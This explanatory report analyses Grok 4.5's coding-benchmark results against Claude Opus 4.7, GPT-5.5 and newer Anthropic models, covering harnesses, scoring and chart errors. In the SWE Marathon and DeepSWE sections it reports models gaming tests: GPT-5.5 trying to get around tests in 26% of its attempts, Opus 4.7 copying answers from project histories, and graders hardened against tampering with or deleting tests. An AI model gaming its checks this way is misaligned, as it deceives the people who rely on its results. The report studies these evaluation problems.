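# Grok 4.5 benchmark results against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

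## The claim, the three models and how coding tests are scored

Grok 4.5 is a large language model, a program that learns to produce text and computer code from large amounts of both. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released it on 8 July 2026. The company aimed it more at programmers and office workers than at people who want to chat. Its main competitors were Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models, and Musk compared it specifically with Claude Opus 4.7. People usually check such comparisons with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

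The comparison mattered to SpaceXAI because the company was trying to catch up. Musk had said earlier in 2026 that his AI unit, then called xAI, had fallen behind on coding, according to The Next Web's *Musk's SpaceXAI ships 'Opus-class' Grok 4.5 to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### What Musk and SpaceXAI claimed

Musk compared Grok 4.5 with Opus three times in less than two weeks, using different wording each time. On 28 June, when engineers at SpaceX and Tesla were already trying the model privately, he wrote that early evaluations showed performance "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. On launch day he called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop*. He then specified a version of Opus, with The Information quoting him as promoting the model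 as "roughly comparable to [Anthropic's] Opus 4.7, but much faster". The newsletter God of Prompt, which describes this statement as a follow-up to the "Opus-class" post, quotes a longer version in which Musk introduces the comparison with "Our internal assessment is that". Another newsletter, Handy AI's *Model Drop*, also attributes the comparison to an internal assessment.

SpaceXAI itself went further in its launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), writing that the model "exceeds comparable leading models" at real engineering tasks.

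These claims differ widely in strength. "Opus-class" is the weakest, because Anthropic releases Opus in numbered versions and the label does not specify one. A model could be well behind the current Opus and still qualify, and it is hard to think of a test result that would refute the claim. The claims about speed, tokens and cost in the same sentence are easier to measure.

"Roughly comparable to Opus 4.7" claims near-equality with one model. It would be wrong if Grok 4.5 did much worse or much better than Opus 4.7 on most tests. Musk's sentence claims outright superiority only in speed. The words "internal assessment" weaken the comparison a little further, since they present it as the company's own judgement, and the quoted wording names no tests. Musk may not have had public benchmarks in mind. Basenor's *Grok 4.5 Explained* (2026), a post on a Tesla accessory shop's blog and so not the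 best source, quotes him as saying that the aim was "real-world usefulness, not benchmarks". It also reports that he shared a benchmark chart on 11 July that put Grok 4.5 second only to Anthropic's Fable in software engineering.

The launch announcement makes the strongest claim because it uses the word "exceeds". But the word "comparable" makes the claim hard to disprove, since any model with a higher score can be declared not comparable. The claim needs that leeway because at least one rival ranks above Grok 4.5 on four of SpaceXAI's own five coding charts. Axios reported that SpaceXAI claimed to outperform some OpenAI and Anthropic models, though not the largest and latest ones. On that reading, the announcement and Musk's post are roughly consistent. Grok 4.5 would be at or somewhat above the level of Opus 4.7, and below the best models of July 2026.

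Observers went beyond Musk's claim, both in Grok 4.5's favor and against it. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) put Grok 4.5 on a par with Opus 4.8, which is newer and generally stronger than Opus 4.7, the model Musk had named. God of Prompt took Musk's choice of Opus 4.7 as an admission that Grok 4.5 was a generation behind.

### The models and their dates

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Position on 8 July |
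|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April | Already superseded by Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April | OpenAI's entry in the launch charts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 May | Newest Opus |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June | Anthropic's strongest model in the charts |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 8 July | New |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | General release announced for 9 July | Absent from the charts |

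When Musk compared Grok 4.5 with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.7 was twelve weeks old and its successor had been out for six weeks. GPT-5.5 also had a successor, GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had limited its release at the Trump administration's request and, Axios reported, planned to open it to everyone the day after Grok 4.5 appeared. That was too late for SpaceXAI's charts, so they use GPT-5.5 to represent OpenAI.

Musk's claim is harder to check because much of the outside testing compared Grok 4.5 with Opus 4.8 and left out Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 matched or beat Opus 4.7 on every chart in the launch announcement that includes both. If Grok 4.5 beats Opus 4.8 on a test, it would therefore probably beat Opus 4.7 too, though confirming that would require running Opus 4.7 on the same test. If Grok 4.5 loses to Opus 4.8, it could still score either higher or lower than Opus 4.7.

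Grok 4.5 was also the first model that SpaceXAI trained together with Cursor, a startup whose code editor has built-in AI agents. SpaceX had exercised an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion and expected to close the deal in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constellation Research, so the two were still separate companies at launch. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training data included trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of Cursor data, which capture how people and AI agents work with code and software tools. Cursor's previous model, Composer 2.5, specialized in coding. For Grok 4.5, the two companies added research papers, science and mathematics problems, and office work other than coding.

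Musk said the underlying model has 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Free Press Journal put that at about three times the size of the model then handling Grok's work on the social network X. SpaceXAI did not confirm the figure in its launch material, and Handy AI noted that the company published no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training, tests and risks. Cursor did confirm that Grok 4.5 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some parts of the network for any given token, so the total number of parameters overstates how much computation each token takes.

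The later stage of training is more directly relevant to benchmark scores. Both companies used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a grade, and is adjusted to make well-graded behaviour more likely. SpaceXAI wrote that this stage covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, mainly multi-step software engineering, and that a single attempt could run for hours. Cursor wrote that, to produce such tasks in bulk, engineers specified a problem and a way to verify the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the environment around it. A coding benchmark also consists of a problem, a working environment and an automatic check. This kind of training is not improper, and other developers do something similar, but it means coding tests measure Grok 4.5 on the kind of work it trained on most. A good score on them is weaker evidence about other kinds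 of work.

As of December 2026, newer models have superseded all three. SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.6 by mid-August, when Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that the model scored about the same as a version of GPT-5.6 on one widely followed index.

### How a coding test works

Most of the tests in SpaceXAI's announcement use agentic tasks, which a model works through in many steps using tools such as a terminal or a file editor. Here is a small invented example.

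Suppose a public library runs its lending desk on a program of forty files that charges one dollar for a late book. A member complains that she was charged for a book she returned on its due date. The fault is in a single comparison, which charges the fee if the return date is on or after the due date instead of only if it is after.

A language model by itself only outputs text, and cannot open a file or run a program. The *harness* is the program around the model that does these things for it. It gives the model the complaint and a description of the available tools, then executes the commands the model writes. The model might begin with a command to search the forty files for the word "fee". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then outputs a command to open the right file, a corrected line, a command to run the program's existing tests, and finally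 a message that it has finished. This takes four or five rounds, and a hard benchmark task can take many more.

Next, a grading script runs its own tests on the repaired program, usually ones the model never saw. One test, which failed before the repair, checks that a book returned on its due date incurs no charge. Another, which passed before the repair, checks that a book returned a day late incurs a one-dollar charge. Both must now pass. A model that deleted the fee would resolve the member's complaint but fail the second test and score zero, because coding benchmarks like this generally give no credit for a partial repair.

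The same model can succeed in one harness and fail in another. One harness might cut off long search results, so that the faulty line of code never reaches the model. Another might automatically run the existing tests after every edit. Developers build their own harnesses and tune model and harness to each other. SpaceXAI has Grok Build, Anthropic has Claude Code and OpenAI has Codex. A test under *provider harnesses* runs each model in its own developer's harness. It measures roughly what a paying customer gets, but the model's contribution to the score can't be separated from the harness's. A test under a *common harness* runs every model in the same program, such as mini-swe-agent, which is deliberately simple and offers little beyond a command line. Differences in score then come from the models, although a bare command line may suit some models better than others. SpaceXAI published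 results of both kinds.

The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt. Results vary between attempts, so testers often run each task several times and average the results. With 100 tasks and four attempts at each, a model that succeeds in 240 of the 400 attempts has a pass@1 of 60%. Pass@1 is much stricter than counting a task as solved if any of the four attempts works, so scores are comparable only if they count attempts in the same way. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving the library task on each attempt has a pass@1 of 50% there, but the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

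*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much intermediate text a model writes for its own use before it answers. More effort tends to raise scores on hard tasks, but it takes longer and also costs more, because developers bill by the token and charge for the reasoning as well as the answer. The setting names follow no common scale. SpaceXAI's charts show the Claude models at "max" and GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", both top settings, and give no setting for Grok 4.5.

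A score is based on a limited number of tasks, and a different set of equally hard tasks would have given a somewhat different score. A *confidence interval* is the range within which the true score plausibly lies. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, with one attempt at each, the usual 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to either side. A score of 60% on 100 tasks has a margin of nearly 10 points each way, so the true score could plausibly be 51% or 69%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Extra attempts at the same tasks help less, because they average out random variation in the model's results on each task but not the variation due to which tasks the testers chose.

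When two models are compared, both scores are uncertain. If one model gets 60% and another 55%, each on its own set of 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so the result doesn't show which is better. Testers can reduce that margin by giving both models the same tasks, because a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and part of the noise cancels out.

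A small test will often show no clear gap between two models that really differ by ten points, so the lack of a gap is poor evidence that they are "roughly comparable". A visible gap may not mean much either. SpaceXAI's charts give no intervals, and one of them puts GPT-5.5 a tenth of a point above Grok 4.5, which is too little to show that either model is better.

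## SpaceXAI's own published results

SpaceXAI's launch announcement contains five bar charts, all for coding tests. The table gives the scores for Grok 4.5, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as percentages of tasks solved. The last two columns show Grok 4.5's lead or deficit in percentage points.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.5 against Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.5 against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
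| DeepSWE 1.0 | 62.0 | 40.12 | 64.31 | +21.9 | −2.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 53 | not shown | 67 | – | −14 |
| SWE Marathon | 29.0 | 16.0 | not shown | +13.0 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 78.9 | 83.4 | +4.4 | −0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7 | 64.3 | 58.6 | +0.4 | +6.1 |

Grok 4.5 beats Opus 4.7 on all four charts that show both models, by 0.4 to 21.9 points. It trails GPT-5.5 on three of the four charts that include GPT-5.5, in one case by only 0.1 points. The table's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score for Opus 4.7 is almost certainly wrong. The real score was about 70%, so Grok 4.5's lead there was closer to 14 points than to 4.

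Musk's phrase "roughly comparable" sets no threshold, but a reasonable reading is that two models are comparable on a test if a rerun, or a different set of equally hard tasks, could easily reverse their order. By that standard, Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 are clearly comparable only on SWE-Bench Pro. On DeepSWE 1.0, a set of software engineering tasks from the data company Datacurve, Grok 4.5 solved about one and a half times as many tasks as Opus 4.7, so "comparable" understates its lead. DeepSWE has two rows in the chart because two testers ran different versions of it in different harnesses. SpaceXAI showed no Opus 4.7 score for the second version, so the chart doesn't allow a comparison there.

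The charts also include Anthropic's newer models, and Grok 4.5 does less well against them.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Grok 4.5 against Opus 4.8 | Grok 4.5 against Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.0 | 62.0 | 55.75 | 66.1 | +6.3 | −4.1 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 53 | 59 | 70 | −6 | −17 |
| SWE Marathon | 29.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | +3.0 | +5.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 78.9 | 84.3 | +4.4 | −1.0 |
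| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7 | 69.2 | 80.4 | −4.5 | −15.7 |

Axios reported that Grok 4.5 outperformed Opus 4.8 on "several key benchmarks" in SpaceXAI's material, where it led in three of the five charts. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) described the results as mixed, with a near-tie at the top of Terminal-Bench and much wider gaps on DeepSWE 1.1 and SWE-Bench Pro.

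### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench gives a model a task to complete using a command line inside a container, a sealed-off working copy of a computer system. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks. Stanford and the Laude Institute led the work, according to Snorkel AI's page *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The page also has a later copy of the results. Harbor, the project whose software runs the tests, gives the examples of assembling proteins for synthesis, debugging code that does several things at once, and fixing security holes.

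Version 2.1 fixes problems such as one in query-optimize, a task in which the model has to improve a database query. In version 2.0, the instructions specified PostgreSQL but the grading tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect of the database language SQL, so a model that followed the instructions could fail. The release note from Terminal-Bench (2026) lists repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine relied on outside software that had changed since the team built the benchmark, and eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably.

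Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents (each a model with its harness) before and after the repairs. The ranking barely changed, but scores rose by up to 12 points, so a score on 2.0 can't replace a score on 2.1.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and no score on 2.1, so SpaceXAI's 83.4% for GPT-5.5 must have come from another source. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists the same score, plus or minus 2.2, for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. Inven Global's *Amidst Codex's Strong Performance... Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.8* described the figure as an internal measurement, but according to a note on the leaderboard, a member of the Terminal-Bench team ran the evaluation and verified the results.

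The leaderboard's standard procedure is five attempts at each task, or 445 in all, so GPT-5.5's lead of a tenth of a point over Grok 4.5 equals less than half an attempt.

### Why two Opus models have the same score

SpaceXAI's chart gives both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 a score of 78.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With Claude Code, Opus 4.8 has that score on the leaderboard, but Opus 4.7 has 69.7%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports 66.1% for Opus 4.7, using a different harness.

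Most likely, someone at SpaceXAI copied Opus 4.8's score into both bars. The error may instead be a typo, since Snorkel AI's later copy of the leaderboard lists Opus 4.7 at 68.9%, one digit away from 78.9%. Either way, the mistake hurt SpaceXAI because it hid most of Grok 4.5's lead over Opus 4.7, the model Musk had named. Using the leaderboard's 69.7% increases that lead from 4.4 points to 13.6.

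That larger lead still depends on Grok 4.5's score of 83.3%, and SpaceXAI did not say which harness produced it. The published scores on this test vary a lot with the harness used.

| Model | SpaceXAI's chart | Own company's harness | Terminus 2 | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 83.3 | 79.3 (Cursor's harness) | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 78.2 | – |
| Fable 5 | 84.3 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
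| Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 82.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 78.9 | 69.7 | 66.1 | – |

Terminus 2 is the Terminal-Bench team's common harness, and mini-SWE-agent is a similarly minimal one from Princeton. Opus 4.8's score varies by eight points across the three harnesses, more than the gap between most of the models in SpaceXAI's chart.

SpaceXAI took scores from different sources for different models. Fable 5's 84.3% comes from Anthropic's system card, and Agentpedia lists the harness as mini-SWE-agent. According to a table in R&D World (2026), the same card gives an updated score of 82.7% for Opus 4.8, but SpaceXAI used the leaderboard's 78.9%. The updated score would reduce Grok 4.5's lead over Opus 4.8 from 4.4 points to 0.6. SpaceXAI's choices did not always favor Grok 4.5, which would have been 0.2 points ahead of Fable 5 instead of one point behind if SpaceXAI had used the leaderboard score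 for that model too. Together with the mistake over Opus 4.7, this looks more like carelessness than bias.

Grok 4.5 has since appeared on the leaderboard. Snorkel AI's copy lists it at 79.3%, plus or minus 2.9, in Cursor's command-line harness, which is four points below its score in the launch chart. The harness, chance or both may account for the difference. The same copy lists GPT-5.5 at 83.2%, Opus 4.8 at 78.9% and Opus 4.7 at 68.9%, each in its developer's harness. This is a fairer comparison than the launch chart, and it puts Grok 4.5 about ten points above Opus 4.7, level with Opus 4.8 and four points behind GPT-5.5.

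Even these gaps are uncertain. A score of 79% on 89 tasks, with one attempt at each, has a 95% margin of error of more than eight points either way. Repeated attempts reduce that somewhat, but the leaderboard's margins of two to three points are too narrow to account for both the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. A four-point lead on the same tasks could therefore be due to chance, though a ten-point lead probably isn't.

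Speed also affects the score. Each task has a time limit, and Anthropic points out that a model that produces text slowly gets through fewer steps before time runs out. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 cut its score by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, which showed that the model could do the work but had run out of time. SpaceXAI advertises Grok 4.5 as fast, and its speed probably raises its score on this test. That is fair to a customer who wants the job done quickly, but the result isn't a pure measure of how well the model can program.

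It is also unclear what reasoning effort the Opus scores reflect. SpaceXAI labels them "max", but the leaderboard has no column for effort, and Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 at "high" for the Terminus 2 result in its system card.

The benchmark also had little room left to separate the best models. Every task in version 2.1 is solvable by at least one agent, and Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored within a point of each other in SpaceXAI's chart. Snorkel AI now lists the test as archived, with OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra in first place at 87.4%, and harder versions have followed.

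### SWE Marathon

SWE Marathon gives models much larger projects. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe 20 tasks that they estimate would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. The model gets two to ten hours. Eleven people wrote the tasks, and most of the lead researchers work at a company called Abundant.

One task is to build a workplace chat service like Slack that runs across several servers and accepts connections over IRC, an older chat system. Hidden tests check the result, with 129 on the service's programming interface, 11 on the IRC connection and 3 on what happens after a crash. An AI agent then operates the service on screen, as a human user would, to judge whether the user interface works. The final mark is the lower of the two results. Another task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large program for managing servers, in a different programming language, and about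 3,600 tests check the outcome.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, making five attempts at each task, for a total of 100 per combination. No combination solved more than 30%. If SpaceXAI followed the same procedure, Grok 4.5's 29.0% means 29 successful attempts out of 100, compared with 16 for Opus 4.7.

The lead of 13 successes favors Grok 4.5 over Opus 4.7 but is not enough to show that it is better. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 11 points, and the lead would just exceed it. But five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and with only 20 tasks, one task that happens to suit a model can add five points to its score. To be "comparable" in the sense used above, the two models would need to be within perhaps ten points of each other, which is a very loose standard when the best scores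 are below 30.

Grok 4.5's first place on this chart is even weaker evidence, because it leads Opus 4.8 by three attempts in a hundred. Fable 5 also scores below Opus 4.8 here, although it beats it on the other four charts. Fable 5 could have a real weakness on very long projects, but the reversal could also be chance, since the test is small. Desai and colleagues warn that one or two runs can't distinguish small differences on projects this long.

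SpaceXAI left GPT-5.5 out of this chart, although Desai and colleagues had tested it in both Codex and Terminus 2. No combination in the paper exceeded 30%, so GPT-5.5 was at most a point ahead of Grok 4.5's 29.0% and may well have been behind. In 26% of its attempts, GPT-5.5 submitted work that plainly tried to get around the tests instead of doing the job, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.7. The benchmark's safeguards caught every such submission that the researchers identified, from any model, so none earned credit.

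Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 either came out too late for the paper or were not among its 13 combinations, and SpaceXAI does not say in its chart who tested them or which harness they used. Speed may have helped Grok 4.5 here as well, since Desai and colleagues attributed 31% of the 526 failures they examined in detail to the model running out of time.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the origin of the rivals' figures

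SpaceXAI wrote beneath its charts that competitors' figures are "drawn from the respective developers' published system cards or benchmark leaderboards". Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 contains the same sentence, so the practice is not unique to SpaceXAI. Using published figures saves a lot of money and protects a company from accusations that it ran a rival's model badly. But each developer chooses the harness, the effort setting and the number of attempts for its own model, and a chart then presents the results as if they came from one experiment.

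The two DeepSWE charts are less exposed to this problem because SpaceXAI credits the runs to outside testers, naming the evaluation company Artificial Analysis for one version and Datacurve for the other. SWE-Bench Pro is a typical example of borrowing. In this test, a model must resolve problems in real, actively maintained software projects, often by changing several files.

The borrowed figures are accurate here. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with benchmark-leading coding and agentic performance* (2026) reported 64.3% for Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the day the model was released. Anthropic gives the same number in its system card for Opus 4.8, and OpenAI used it in the launch post for GPT-5.5, which is also the source of GPT-5.5's 58.6%. Only the Fable 5 figure differs, with SpaceXAI giving 80.4% and R&D World giving 80.0% from Anthropic's document. This 0.4-point difference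 hardly matters because Grok 4.5 is about 15 points behind Fable 5.

The scores come from different test setups. Anthropic averages its scores over five trials. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" effort in a research environment, and says the output may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get. OpenAI's figure covers the public portion of the benchmark. SpaceXAI did not say how it ran Grok 4.5.

On this test Grok 4.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 0.4 points, so Musk's claim that the two are roughly equal is true. Desai and colleagues count 1,865 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Even if every developer had used all of them, each score would have a margin of error of about two points, several times the gap.

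By July, however, matching Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro was a smaller achievement than it had been in April. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort setting matched Opus 4.7 at its highest, so Grok 4.5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 at its lowest setting. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was only 2.6 points behind Grok 4.5.

Grok 4.5's 6.1-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro is its only win over GPT-5.5 in the charts. The lead is probably too large to be chance, but differences in setup could account for part of it, and SWE-Bench Pro has flaws of its own. GPT-5.5 also does poorly on this test by its own standards. Opus 4.7 beats it by 5.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro but loses to it by almost 14 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with each model run in its developer's harness. The choice of test also affects how Grok 4.5 compares with Opus 4.7, since it looks comparable on SWE-Bench Pro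 and much better on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### Cursor's results and the missing office tests

Cursor published a separate launch post with its own chart. For SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, it also used rival developers' self-reported scores. Cursor added SWE-Bench Multilingual, which tests whether a model's skill extends beyond the most popular one or two programming languages, using 300 software problems in nine languages. Anthropic reports scores of 80.5% for Opus 4.7 and 84.4% for Opus 4.8 on this test.

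Cursor ran GPT-5.5 itself because no score had been published. OpenAI's launch post does not include the test, and Anthropic's comparison table has a dash for it. Unlike a self-reported score, this one risks being too low, because Cursor was launching a competitor and had little reason to look for the settings that suit GPT-5.5. Cursor states in a footnote that the score comes from an internal run, but does not give the harness or effort setting. Those details could matter, since switching GPT-5.5 from Codex to Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench lowers its score by five points. Cursor left out results from its own test, CursorBench, because part of Cursor's code had ended up in Grok 4.5's training data.

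SpaceXAI said that Grok 4.5 also outperformed comparable models on "knowledge work", but none of the results above cover office work. The "Excels at Office work" section of its announcement describes the model building Excel workbooks from web research, drawing diagrams in PowerPoint and writing clear prose in Word. The section includes an example request for a five-slide quarterly business review but gives no scores.

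SpaceXAI could have run Grok 4.5 on suitable existing tests and added a sixth chart. OpenAI had published GPT-5.5's results on GDPval, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, and Anthropic's system card compares Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on financial analysis and other professional work.

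## DeepSWE under provider harnesses and under a common one

Grok 4.5's biggest lead over Opus 4.7 in SpaceXAI's charts is on DeepSWE 1.0, where it scored 62.0% and Opus 4.7 scored 40.1%, each in its own developer's harness. In a common harness, on the revised version of the test, Grok 4.5 scored 53%, but Opus 4.7 seems to have no published score in that setup. It is therefore unclear which model would score higher under equal conditions, though indirect evidence suggests they would be close.

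### How Datacurve built the test

Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from changes programmers have already made to public software, so a model may have seen the solution during training. Datacurve, which builds training data for coding models, instead had programmers write 113 new tasks and never submitted the solutions to the projects. Many of these programmers maintain or regularly contribute to the software they wrote tasks for, Datacurve engineer Shi said in the conference talk *DeepSWE* (2026). The tasks cover 91 open-source projects in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Most projects supply a single task, so a model gains little from knowing one of them well.

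In one DeepSWE task, the model has to extend etree, a library for handling XML documents, with functions that compare two documents, turn the differences into a patch, apply or reverse the patch, and merge competing changes. VentureBeat reported that the average DeepSWE prompt has 2,158 characters, less than half as many as in SWE-Bench Pro, but the reference solution adds 668 lines of code across seven files, compared with 120 lines across five files in SWE-Bench Pro.

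Each task has handwritten tests that check what the finished software does, regardless of how the model organized the code. For example, if a task asks for a function that runs both immediate and delayed callbacks, the tests call it with each kind and check the results. They don't require a helper function with a particular name, so a model can pass with a solution the task's author never considered.

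Each attempt runs in a sealed container whose only internet access is the connection to the model. Datacurve runs the full set four times for each model and effort setting, always in mini-SWE-agent, and reports pass@1. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, an attempt that runs out of time or exceeds the model's context window counts as a failure. Datacurve excludes attempts that fail because of a fault at the model's provider.

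Datacurve publishes the tasks with their solutions, so newer models could train on them. That is unlikely to have helped Grok 4.5 much, because SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives January 2026 as the cutoff for its main training data, and DeepSWE appeared in late May.

Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each of the first version's 113 reference solutions through its own grading program, and four failed. Kim left open whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable, or outside software had changed. Even if no model could pass those four tasks, they would lower each model's score by at most 3.5 points, which matters little for a comparison.

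### What changed in version 1.1

Datacurve released version 1.1 in June 2026 with the same 113 tasks and stricter grading. In version 1.0, a model could in principle tamper with the testing software in its container. Now the model saves its changes with Git, and the grader applies them to a fresh copy of the project outside that container. The test report also lists every required test by name, so deleting a test counts as failing it. Datacurve also removed some unreliable tests and fixed problems caused by outdated external software.

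Another change prevents the model from accessing later versions of a project. Datacurve had caught Opus 4.7 copying answers from project histories on SWE-Bench Pro. Its score on DeepSWE version 1.0 should be free of this kind of cheating, because Datacurve searched the public projects for code resembling the solutions before releasing version 1.1 and found none.

Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) compares ten combinations of model and effort setting on both versions. Scores changed by an average of 3.3 points, some rising and others falling. GPT-5.5 at its top setting fell from 70% to 67%, and Opus 4.8 rose from 58% to 59%. The order at the top stayed the same, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 9.1 points and GPT-5.5 at medium effort gained 6. A score on one version is therefore only a rough guide to the score on the other.

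### The same models in different harnesses

The table shows the published scores at the highest effort setting listed for each model. The figures after "±" are Datacurve's margins.

| Model | Version 1.0, provider harness | Version 1.0, mini-SWE-agent | Version 1.1, mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 66.1 | – | 70 ± 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3 | 70 ± 3 | 67 ± 6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0 | – | 53 |
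| Opus 4.8 | 55.8 | 58 ± 2 | 59 ± 2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.1 | 54 ± 5 | – |

Artificial Analysis (2026) produced the first column as part of its Coding Agent Index. It ran Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, GPT-5.5 in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code, with three attempts at each task. Datacurve produced the other two columns. SpaceXAI's launch charts don't give Grok 4.5's effort setting, but the model card lists it as "high".

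Under provider harnesses, Grok 4.5 is six points ahead of Opus 4.8 and two behind GPT-5.5. Under mini-SWE-agent, it is six points behind Opus 4.8 and 14 behind GPT-5.5. Grok 4.5 scores nine points lower in the last column than in the first, while the other three models with scores in both columns score about three or four points higher.

The new version of the test probably explains less than half of the drop. Among the ten combinations that Datacurve ran on both versions, the largest drop was 3.8 points. If the new version lowered Grok 4.5's score by no more than that, the harness is the obvious candidate for the remaining five points or so. Grok Build may raise the model's score, or mini-SWE-agent may lower it. Chance could also account for some of the drop.

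Opus 4.7 gives a cleaner comparison because both of its scores are from version 1.0. It solved 54% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 40% in Claude Code, the harness Anthropic built for it. Datacurve reports a five-point margin of error for the higher score. If the other score is about as uncertain, the margin on the difference is about seven points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap.

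The harness may not explain all of the difference, because the two testers may also have treated failed runs differently. Artificial Analysis' current *Coding Agent Index Methodology* generally gives a zero to any attempt that ends in an error, whereas Datacurve excludes provider-side errors. If Artificial Analysis applied the same rule in July and many Claude Code runs ended in provider-side errors, Opus 4.7 would have lost points for reasons unrelated to its ability.

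A lower effort setting could also explain part of the 14-point gap, though probably not all of it. SpaceXAI and Datacurve both list Opus 4.7 at "max", but SpaceXAI's labels for Claude's effort settings may be wrong, and the setting matters a lot on this test. On version 1.1, GPT-5.5 scores 54% at medium effort and 67% at its top setting. A Datacurve announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *Opus 4.8 is now on DeepSWE*, put Opus 4.8 at "high" 6% above Opus 4.7 at "xhigh", which implies that Opus 4.7 scores roughly 45% to 48% one step below its maximum.

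Much of Grok 4.5's 22-point lead over Opus 4.7 comes from Opus 4.7's poor result in Claude Code. On version 1.0, Grok 4.5's best published score is 62 and Opus 4.7's is 54. Those scores come from different harnesses and testers, so even this eight-point lead is uncertain.

### The missing score for Opus 4.7

A score for Opus 4.7 on version 1.1 in mini-SWE-agent would settle most of this, but Datacurve doesn't seem to have published one. Its results for 14 June cover eight models, and its *DeepSWE* (2026), updated on 20 June, covers nine. Both include Opus 4.8 and the older, weaker Sonnet 4.6, but not Opus 4.7. Epoch AI's results page for the model, *Claude Opus 4.7*, has no DeepSWE score either. SpaceXAI's chart for version 1.1 also omits Opus 4.7, probably because there was no score to copy.

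Grok 4.5 scored 53% on version 1.1 of DeepSWE, and Opus 4.7 scored 54% on version 1.0. These results don't establish a tie, because scores have moved by up to nine points between versions. If Opus 4.7's score changed by no more than those of the models that Datacurve ran on both versions, it would be between 50% and 63% on version 1.1.

Opus 4.8 helps narrow that range. It beat Opus 4.7 by four points on version 1.0 in mini-SWE-agent and scored 59% on version 1.1. If the gap stayed about the same, Opus 4.7 would score around 55% on version 1.1, two points above Grok 4.5. This estimate could easily be off by enough to put either model ahead, but it makes a 22-point lead for Grok 4.5 in this harness very unlikely. It also fits Musk's phrase "roughly comparable" better than SpaceXAI's published chart does.

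Filling the gap would be straightforward because Datacurve's *DeepSWE* documentation gives the commands for running the test, which also works with Claude Code and Codex. Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost an average of $18.19 per task on version 1.0, so four full runs would cost about $8,000.

### How precise the scores are

Even a score for Opus 4.7 would leave some doubt, because there are only 113 tasks. For a score of 53%, the standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47 / 113), or about 4.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error (1.96 standard errors) is about nine points. Grok 4.5 could plausibly have scored 44% or 62% on a different set of 113 equally hard tasks.

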